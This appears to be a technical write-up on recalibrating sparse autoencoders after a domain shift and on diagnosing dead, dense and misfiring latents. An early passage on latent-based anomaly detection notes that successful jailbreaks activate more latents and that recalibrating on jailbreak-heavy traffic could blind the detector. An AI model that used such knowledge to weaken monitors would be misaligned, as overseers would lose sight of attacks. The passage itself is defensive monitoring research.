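Here s is the median reconstruction error on the training data, f_i is the value of latent i, and p_i is its firing rate on the training data. At the same value, a latent that fired less often in training adds more to the score. For example, a latent with a value of 2 adds 13.8 if it fired on 0.1 percent of training tokens and 4.4 if it fired on 10 percent.

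The table shows how well the score and two standard measures separated text with typos from clean text. The values are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

Refitting each threshold on text with typos to restore the old firing rate would remove much of this signal, because the excess firings of rare latents would disappear. Refitting the biases could also reduce the reconstruction error. The detector would then classify typos as normal, which would suit someone who expects typos and wants to detect something else, but not someone monitoring for any departure from the training data. In Llama, successful jailbreaks also activated more latents than failed ones, so recalibrating on traffic that contains many jailbreaks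 could make them harder to detect. Running the detector on a frozen copy of the autoencoder avoids this problem.

A TopK autoencoder fixes the number of active latents, so that number can't be used to detect unfamiliar inputs, but the latents' values can. Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) trained a TopK autoencoder on an image classifier in *Sparsity as a Key* and found that each class had its own set of core latents. Unfamiliar images activated the core latents of whichever class the classifier mistook them for, but more weakly and more evenly than real members of that class did.

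Their detector divides each core latent's value by the sum of all the core latents' values, then measures how far the result is from the class's usual pattern, so multiplying all the values by the same number wouldn't change the score. But adjusting each latent's strength separately to match its old average could remove much of the difference the detector relies on.

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare an image's latents with the average for its predicted class at several layers of the classifier. On a vision transformer, their method had an average AUROC of 0.924 across eight unfamiliar datasets, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven other methods. On ResNet-50, an older type of network, it led by only 0.003 (0.896 to 0.893).

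They also used a vision-language model to name each latent's concept, then checked whether the concepts active on an image matched what it showed. The match was worse for unfamiliar images, which suggests that some of the changed activity is misfiring. But the worse match may be partly due to the names, which were based on the 25 familiar images that activated each latent most strongly and may be too narrow to cover weaker but correct firings.

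### Using pairs to hold the content fixed

Paired examples keep the content the same, so they can show how much of a change comes from the domain. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) studied images of prostate tissue from two scanning setups. Their autoencoder had 3,840 latents, and their data included 8,141 aligned image pairs, with one image from each setup. Since both images in a pair show the same tissue, differences between their latents come from the imaging, not the disease.

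Witte and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify the setup from the latents. They zeroed the latents that most strongly indicated the second setup, then trained another classifier on images from the first setup to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. The table gives its average AUROC, in percent.

| Test images | All latents | 256 latents removed | 3,500 latents removed |
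|---|---|---|---|
| Two known setups | 69.3 | 69.6 | 69.2 |
| Four unseen setups | 60.9 | 61.0 | 62.2 |

The gains were small and uneven. On images of thin tissue sections, a classifier without an autoencoder scored 60.5, while one that used an autoencoder with 3,500 latents removed scored 58.6. Keeping only 340 latents may also have helped simply because a smaller classifier overfits less.

Many of the latents that distinguished the setups responded to similar or identical tissue in both. They seem to have detected real structures, but more strongly in one setup than the other. Removing such a latent discards what it detects, whereas correcting its offset or strength would preserve it. The offset would be easy to estimate from the image pairs by averaging the difference in the latent's pre-activation between the two images in each pair. Witte and colleagues did not try this correction.

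For text, one can put source documents into the target domain's template and measure how the firing rates change. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly compares clean and altered prompts, using a frozen autoencoder. Adding context or a wrapper around the prompt changed the set of active latents more than small local edits did. A new domain's format can therefore change many firing rates even if its subject matter is familiar. Added context can also introduce new concepts, so a wrapper with little content of its own makes a cleaner test.

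### Does a domain have a correct L0?

Restoring the old L0 lets individual firing rates change, but it assumes that tokens in both domains contain the same number of concepts on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that each training distribution has a correct L0, and that a wrong value damages the latents.

In one experiment, BatchTopK autoencoders were trained on synthetic activations built from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. With an L0 of 11, the autoencoder learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, it still learned many features correctly but mixed others together. With an L0 of 5, every latent contained parts of several features.

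Mixing occurs at a low L0 because it improves reconstruction. If two features often occur together but only one latent can fire, a direction between them captures part of both. At an L0 of 5, the autoencoder with mixed latents had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one with the correct directions.

Real language models have no list of true features to check against, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a proxy:

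c_dec = average of |cos(d_i, d_j)| over all pairs of latents

Here d_i and d_j are decoder directions. Latents that contain parts of the same features point in more similar directions, which raises the average. In the synthetic data, c_dec was lowest at the correct L0. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and near that L0, small groups of latents classified text best. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider too low. They caution that c_dec can be nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so it is more useful for ruling out bad L0 values than for finding the best one.

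These results do not apply directly to recalibration, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a new autoencoder at each L0. Refitting thresholds leaves the decoder directions unchanged, so c_dec is the same at every L0 and cannot help to choose one. A frozen autoencoder with the wrong L0 will miss concepts or fire falsely, but its directions won't start to mix. Raising L0 also cannot separate directions that mixed during training. Even further training may not separate them. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gradually raised L0 from 2 to 11 during training, many latents were still wrong at the end.

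The correct L0 still depends on the data. In synthetic data like theirs, it is the sum of the features' frequencies, so a concept whose frequency rises from 1 to 30 percent of tokens adds 0.29 to it. If 100 concepts spread this much and nothing else changes, an L0 of 50 should rise to 79. Restoring the old value would remove 37 percent of the firings, even if all of them were correct.

A single L0 may also suit some latents better than others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs that an L0 of 750 in Gemma 2 2B was too high for some latents and too low for others, probably because a BatchTopK autoencoder can't give each latent its own threshold.

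### Choosing a target

| Target | Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old firing rates | Each concept is equally common in both domains | Concepts have become more or less common |
| Old L0 | Tokens contain equally many concepts on average | The new text is simpler or more complex |
| Reconstruction loss with the old penalty | Firings that reduce the error are correct | Old latents substitute for missing directions |
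| Labelled or model-judged firings | The labels describe what the latent detects | Labels are wrong or too few |

Fitting thresholds to the loss is usually safer than matching old rates, because the best threshold doesn't depend directly on how common the concept is. But false firings can also lower the loss. Suppose the new domain has a concept of magnitude 10 that the dictionary lacks, and its direction has a cosine of 0.6 with that of an old latent. The old latent then has a pre-activation of 6, and firing reduces the squared error by 36. If the penalty for firing is 9, the latent will fire at the fitted threshold even though its own concept is absent.

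Labels can be used to detect this mistake, but it would also be a mistake to restore a latent's old precision, the share of its firings that are correct. Suppose a latent has a recall of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Its precision is 49 percent when its concept is on 1 percent of tokens and 98 percent when the concept is on 30 percent, even though the latent hasn't changed. Restoring the old precision would mean lowering the threshold until about half of the firings were false. Recall and the false-positive rate are better for comparing domains because neither depends directly on how common the concept is.

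Measuring recall requires labels for tokens on which the latent does not fire. Rare concepts require many such labels, since a random sample of 1,000 tokens contains on average only one token with a concept that occurs on 0.1 percent of them. Labelling more of the tokens whose pre-activations are just below the threshold finds more misses per label, but the recall estimate must then correct for the uneven sampling.

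A language model can do some of the judging. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes a test in which the judge must find the one text among several that doesn't activate a latent. The latent's score is the judge's accuracy, averaged over weak and strong activations. To check for a change of meaning, one could show the judge several source-domain texts that activate the latent and one target-domain text that also does. If the judge consistently picks out the target text, the latent may have changed meaning, or the judge may be responding to the new domain's style. Including target texts that don't activate the latent would help distinguish these explanations. The test can't measure recall, because a latent that fires on only a few obvious examples could still score well.

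Researchers could compare all four targets directly on synthetic data. *SynthSAEBench* lets them set each feature's frequency and strength. They could train an autoencoder, change only the frequencies, and refit its thresholds to each target. They could then repeat the test with the original frequencies and an added offset. A good target should leave the thresholds almost unchanged when only the frequencies differ, but restore the correct firings when there is an offset.

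## Which dead, dense and misfiring latents can recalibration repair?

Recalibration can make a latent fire on more or fewer tokens, but it doesn't change the order of those tokens by pre-activation. It can therefore repair a faulty latent only if tokens with the latent's concept still have higher pre-activations than other tokens. No published experiment appears to have sorted an autoencoder's faulty latents this way after a domain shift.

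### Why the ranking of tokens stays the same

On any token x, a latent's pre-activation has the form

z = (w·x)/C + c

Here w is the latent's encoder row, C is the input scale, and c is the part that is the same for every token, including the encoder bias and the effect of subtracting a centre from the input. Recalibration changes only C and c. Since C is positive, the tokens stay ranked by w·x, and the threshold determines how far down that ranking the latent fires.

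A ROC curve plots a latent's recall against its false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The curve depends only on how the latent's pre-activation ranks tokens, so recalibration can't change the curve, only the latent's position on it, called the operating point. Researchers should draw the curve from pre-activations, because a latent's final values are zero on every token where it is inactive and can't rank those tokens.

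Per-token normalisation is an exception. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, divide each language-model activation by its length. If an autoencoder does this after subtracting a centre, moving the centre can reorder tokens. For example, with an encoder row of (1, 0) and no normalisation, the token (3, 4) ranks above (2, 0) wherever the centre is. With normalisation and a centre of zero, their pre-activations are 0.6 and 1. Moving the centre to (0, 4) changes them to 1 and 0.45, which reverses the order.

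TopK is another exception, because it keeps only the latents with the highest pre-activations on each token. A latent with a pre-activation of 5 on one token and 4 on another may fire only on the second, if other latents' pre-activations are lower there. Changing other latents' biases can change which tokens this one fires on, even though its own pre-activations rank the tokens in the same order. Running the autoencoder with fixed thresholds instead of TopK removes the exception.

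Giving newlines, template markers and ordinary words separate offsets also reorders tokens, but only between classes.

### One latent, two groups of tokens

Suppose a latent detects a concept, and its pre-activations form two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. The curve for tokens without the concept is centred on 0, and the curve for tokens with it is centred on 4. With a threshold of 3, the latent fires on 84 percent of tokens with the concept and 0.13 percent of tokens without it.

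If a domain shift adds 2 to every pre-activation, the false-firing rate rises from 0.13 to 16 percent. If the concept is present on 1 percent of tokens, the latent's overall firing rate rises from about 1 to 17 percent, which makes it dense, and only 6 percent of its firings are correct. Raising the threshold to 5 restores both original rates. Lowering the encoder bias by 2 does the same and also corrects the latent's values.

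Now suppose there is no offset, but the concept's tokens centre on 1 instead of 4. A threshold that keeps false firings at 0.13 percent catches only about 2 percent of the concept's tokens. Lowering the threshold to 0 brings this back up to 84 percent, but the latent then fires on half of all other tokens. The table shows the cases in between.

| Centre of the concept's tokens | AUROC | Recall at 0.13% false firings | False firings at 84% recall |
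|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.998 | 84% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 16% | 16% |
| 1 | 0.760 | 2.3% | 50% |

No threshold would make that latent useful for a rare concept, even though its AUROC is 0.921. A better test than AUROC is to set the threshold so that the false-positive rate matches the source domain's, then compare recall. This takes a lot of labels, because a false-positive rate of 0.13 percent produces only about 13 false firings among 10,000 tokens without the concept. With so few, the estimated rate has a typical error of more than a quarter of its value.

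If the two domains are two versions of one model, running the same text through both gives a rough, label-free test of whether recalibration can repair a latent. Suppose the latent fires on 3,000 of a million tokens in the original model. The test takes the 3,000 tokens with the highest pre-activations in each version and counts how many are in both sets. If 2,900 are, a new bias or threshold can restore nearly all of the old firings, but if only 500 are, no bias or threshold can restore the old pattern. Even then, the latent may not need retraining, because the fine-tuned model may use the concept on different tokens. Reading some of the new top tokens would help to show whether it does.

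### Dead latents

It makes sense to correct the offset and scale for the whole dictionary first, then look at the latents that are still silent.

If an offset has lowered a latent's median pre-activation but the tokens with its highest pre-activations still carry its concept, raising its encoder bias by the same amount should revive it. In a TopK autoencoder, a latent can also go silent because an offset has raised the pre-activations of competing latents. Simon and colleagues saw latents recover after being outcompeted during training, within about 200,000 steps and even with the decoder bias frozen, because the winning latents' weights changed and their activations shrank. This can't happen when the weights are frozen, so reviving the latent requires correcting the competitors' biases or replacing TopK with thresholds.

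A latent may fire too rarely because its threshold is too high. Suppose every pre-activation in the two-group example shrinks by half. The concept's tokens now centre on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and only 2 percent of them exceed the threshold of 3. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 restores the old behaviour exactly. If many latents have shrunk by the same factor, the input scale should be refitted. If only one has shrunk, only that latent's threshold needs refitting.

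A BatchTopK autoencoder has a single threshold, so lowering it to revive one latent adds firings throughout the dictionary. Converting the autoencoder to JumpReLU solves this by giving each latent its own threshold. The post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* describes separate thresholds as JumpReLU's advantage in theory, but reports that the original version is hard to train. Training took about 2 billion tokens, and L0 hardly fell for roughly the first billion. For a few faulty latents, setting the thresholds directly from labelled tokens should be easier than learning them by gradient descent.

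A latent can be dead in the target domain because its concept is absent there. For example, a latent for chess openings should not fire on medical notes, so its threshold should not change. To check that the latent still works, one can put source texts about chess into the target domain's format and run them through the target model. If the latent fires on them, it needs no repair.

If the concept is present but its tokens rank no higher than others, the encoder row no longer detects it. If a linear probe trained on labelled target tokens finds the concept, the model still represents it along another direction, and the encoder row has to change. If the probe fails too, the concept may be gone from that layer, in which case retraining the autoencoder would not bring it back.

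**Some latents are already dead on the source domain**, which Chaudhry and colleagues call feature starvation. A ReLU latent that never fires gets no gradient, so its encoder row stops updating. Raising its bias later would make it fire, but only on tokens that happen to line up with a row that was never fully trained. It is best to list these latents before the domain shift and leave them out of the repair.

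Chaudhry and colleagues attribute starvation to dictionaries whose directions are too similar. They tested this on synthetic data with 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions. Each direction combined its own random component with a component shared by all of them. Without the shared component, every method worked reasonably well. When the shared component was large enough that two directions typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, 97.7 percent of the latents in a TopK autoencoder died.

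Part of this could have a simpler cause. If the synthetic features only take positive values, each active one adds to the shared direction, which gives the activations a large mean. Simon and colleagues found that a large mean alone kills latents, so the experiment is worth repeating with centred activations.

Chaudhry and colleagues' remedy is a new training loss, with a sparsity penalty that differs between latents and a second penalty on their squared values. On the synthetic data, it cut dead latents to 41 percent. In autoencoders with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3.1 8B, it left 39 to 55 percent dead, compared with 80 to 88 percent for TopK, but these autoencoders explained less of the variance (20 percent, against 51 for TopK, at an L0 of about 32). On Pythia-70M, the loss reduced dead latents from 13.9 to 1.3 percent at an L0 of about 32, but raised them from 2.3 to 6.6 percent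 at an L0 of about 16.

The comparison puts TopK at a disadvantage because Chaudhry and colleagues trained it without the auxiliary loss that usually prevents dead latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used that loss and found few dead latents in either TopK or JumpReLU autoencoders. Chaudhry and colleagues also suspect that some of their inactive latents in Llama are highly specialised and did not fire because there was too little data.

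### Are dense latents faults at all?

Before repairing a dense latent, one should check whether it was already dense on the source domain. Researchers disagree about whether such latents are useful.

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents are a by-product of training. They took the dense latents of an autoencoder for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace those latents span from the model's activations, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, the new autoencoder still learned dense ones, so the density evidently comes from the activations.

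They also identified the functions of some of these latents. Several track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text. The activations of one pair rise and fall with the model's uncertainty about the next token. Such latents should fire at different rates if the new domain has short messages instead of long documents, or text that is harder to predict, so restoring their old rates would be a mistake.

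Other dense latents, in the middle layers, seem to track the topic of the current text. In one text, a pair switched between facts about casinos and the search for a buyer, and in another between healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model along 11 such pairs and asked a language model to judge which side of the pair the output resembled. The judge was unsure about 2 to 5 percent of the time when given examples from the same text, but 53 to 80 percent of the time when the examples came from other texts. Because a latent like this has no fixed concept, no set of labels could show it misfiring.

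However, they explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of autoencoders and found that the latents contributing most to the total activation were harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest. The ten latents that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8 percent of the total activation on each token, and over 30 percent in some autoencoders. These latents are worth checking first after a domain shift, because an error in one of them can affect a large share of the total activation.

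Smith and colleagues added a training penalty on the square of each latent's firing rate to prevent dense latents. This largely eliminated them but made reconstruction slightly worse. It also tended to improve interpretability scores when frequent latents were given more weight, although the team was unsure whether it was an improvement overall. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a separate post reporting this result, objected that dense latents may be the axes of a space the model always uses. If so, splitting them into rarer latents could raise the scores while moving the dictionary further from the model's real features.

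Such a penalty is riskier in recalibration than in training, because the weights are frozen and other latents cannot learn to represent part of what a dense latent represents. Suppose a template puts a concept on every token, and the latent for it reduces the squared error by 100 each time it fires. If the penalty at a firing rate of p is 9(p + 10p²), the marginal penalty for one more firing is 9(1 + 20p), which reaches 100 when p is about 0.51. Fitting the threshold to this loss would silence a good latent on about half of the tokens where it should fire.

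### Dense latents that come in pairs

Many dense latents have a partner that points in almost exactly the opposite direction. Sun and colleagues score this by multiplying the cosine similarity of two latents' encoder rows by that of their decoder directions. An exactly opposite pair scores 1, since both cosines are −1. Most latents that fired on more than 30 percent of tokens scored above 0.9.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, explains why. The proof concerns a quantity that varies along a single line, in an autoencoder whose latents can't be negative. If the quantity sits at its minimum on more than half of the tokens, the best dictionary spends one latent on it. Otherwise it spends two, pointing opposite ways from a centre. (This dividing line holds when the sparsity penalty is small.)

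An offset makes one partner fire more often and the other less often. Suppose the quantity follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one partner fires above 0.5 and the other below -0.5, so that each fires on 31 percent of tokens. An offset of +1 raises the first partner's rate to 69 percent and lowers the second's to 7 percent.

New thresholds can't fully repair this. JumpReLU thresholds are positive, and even a threshold of 0 brings the weaker partner back only to 16 percent. Changing the biases can repair it, by subtracting 1 from one partner and adding 1 to the other. If the two corrections are fitted separately and don't come out equal and opposite, something other than an offset has changed.

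The workshop abstract *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that individual dense latents change when training starts from a different random seed, but the space they span stays the same. This is another reason to correct the offset for the whole group instead of tuning each dense latent separately.

### Latents that have become dense

A latent that was sparse on the source domain and is dense on the target is a better candidate for repair.

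An **offset** has raised the latent's median pre-activation. Lowering the encoder bias by the same amount should reduce the firing rate, and most of the remaining firings should be on inputs that contain the latent's concept.

If all activations have grown by the same factor, refitting the input scale fixes the problem and should repair many latents at once. If only some tokens' activations have grown, a latent can fire on them because they are long, even if they barely match what it detects. For example, an activation of length 100 with a cosine of 0.05 to the encoder row has a pre-activation of 5, while one of length 10 with a cosine of 0.4 has a pre-activation of only 4. No threshold can exclude the first without also excluding the second. Plotting the latent's firings against activation length would reveal this problem. The simplest remedy is to skip the few extreme tokens when running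 the autoencoder.

**A latent can be dense because its concept is always present.** For example, a latent for "reply from an assistant" should fire throughout an assistant's replies. If its firing rate drops when the same text goes through the model without the template, and its firings look right to a reader, it should stay as it is. By Dorrell's result, an autoencoder trained on the new domain might well use two latents for this concept instead of one. The old latent still detects the concept, but with more activation than necessary.

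### Misfiring latents

A latent has a **wrong operating point** when its ROC curve is as good as it was on the source domain but its threshold is at the wrong place on the curve, as with the +2 offset above. A new bias or threshold is enough to repair it.

A latent may respond to something in the new domain that was rare or absent in the old one. Dorrell applied a GPT-2 autoencoder trained on English web text to other kinds of text. One latent that responded to islands and beaches on web pages fired inside nested indentations in code. Another that responded to French loan words on web pages fired widely on French Wikipedia.

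In the two-group example, suppose the latent's values centre on 6 for code indentations and on 4 for tokens with the concept. A threshold of 8 excludes 98 percent of the indentations but also almost every token with the concept, so recalibration can't help. If the indentations centred on 2, a threshold of 4 would exclude 98 percent of them and keep half of the concept's tokens, which may be good enough for some uses.

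The French latent may be working correctly and may have detected French all along. "French loan words" was a reasonable name for it because French appears mostly as loan words on English web pages. In that case, only the latent's description needs to change, not its parameters.

Dorrell found these cases with a test that needs no labels. In an optimal dictionary, no latent fires *only* when another one does. If "labrador" fired only together with "dog", merging or splitting the two would lower the loss. So one can run the autoencoder on the new text and look for pairs in which one latent never fires without the other. There were no such pairs among about 3,700 active latents on the original web text or English Wikipedia, but they appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on code. On French text, for instance, the loan-word latent fired whenever a latent for "as" or "like" did.

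The test shows that the dictionary no longer fits, but not whether the weights are the cause. If an offset has made one latent fire almost everywhere, others will hardly ever fire without it, and correcting its bias could remove the violation. The test is therefore worth running both before and after recalibration. Rare latents can also fail by chance. A latent that fires ten times has about a one in a thousand chance of coinciding every time with an unrelated latent that fires on half of all tokens, and a large dictionary has millions of pairs. Dorrell derived the condition for a simple L1 penalty and regards it as necessary but not sufficient for a good dictionary.

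Fine-tuning may turn the direction along which the model represents a concept. If the new direction makes an angle φ with the encoder row, the distance between the two groups in the example shrinks from 4 to 4 cos φ. At 41 degrees the distance is 3, and recall at the old false-positive rate falls from 84 to 50 percent. At 60 degrees the distance is 2, and recall falls to 16 percent. Small rotations do little harm, but after a large one, refitting the threshold can raise recall only by allowing more false firings.

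If a linear probe separates the concept's tokens much better than the latent's pre-activations do, the latent's encoder row is out of date. For a single important latent, that row can be replaced with the probe's direction, which changes only 2,304 weights in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. The decoder direction may also need replacing if the concept's direction has moved so far that the old decoder direction no longer reconstructs it.

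### Causes and repairs

| Fault and cause | Test | What to refit | When weights must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead: offset | Median has fallen, top tokens still carry the concept | Encoder bias | Top tokens no longer carry the concept |
| Dead: threshold too high | Concept's tokens rank first but stay below the threshold | Input scale if many latents shrank, otherwise the threshold | Other tokens start firing before the concept's do |
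| Dead: concept absent | Latent fires on source examples in the target format | Nothing | Never for this cause |
| Dead: direction unused | Concept's tokens rank no higher than others | Nothing | A probe finds the concept along another direction |
| Dead: starved in training | Latent was silent on a large source sample | Nothing | Always, if the latent is to be useful |
| Dense: offset | Median has risen | Encoder bias | Firings remain mostly false after the correction |
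| Dense: longer activations | Firing follows activation length | Input scale if all tokens grew, otherwise set the long tokens aside | The long tokens themselves need decoding |
| Dense: concept always present | Firings look right, and their rate falls without the template | Nothing | Never for this cause |
| Misfiring: wrong operating point | Old recall is attainable at the old false-positive rate | Encoder bias or threshold | ROC curve is worse than on the source |
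| Misfiring: new correlates | Other tokens rank above the concept's | Nothing, though a new description may fit | The original concept must be told apart from the new one |
| Misfiring: shifted encoder direction | A probe ranks tokens much better than the latent does | Nothing | Recall is too low at an acceptable false-positive rate |
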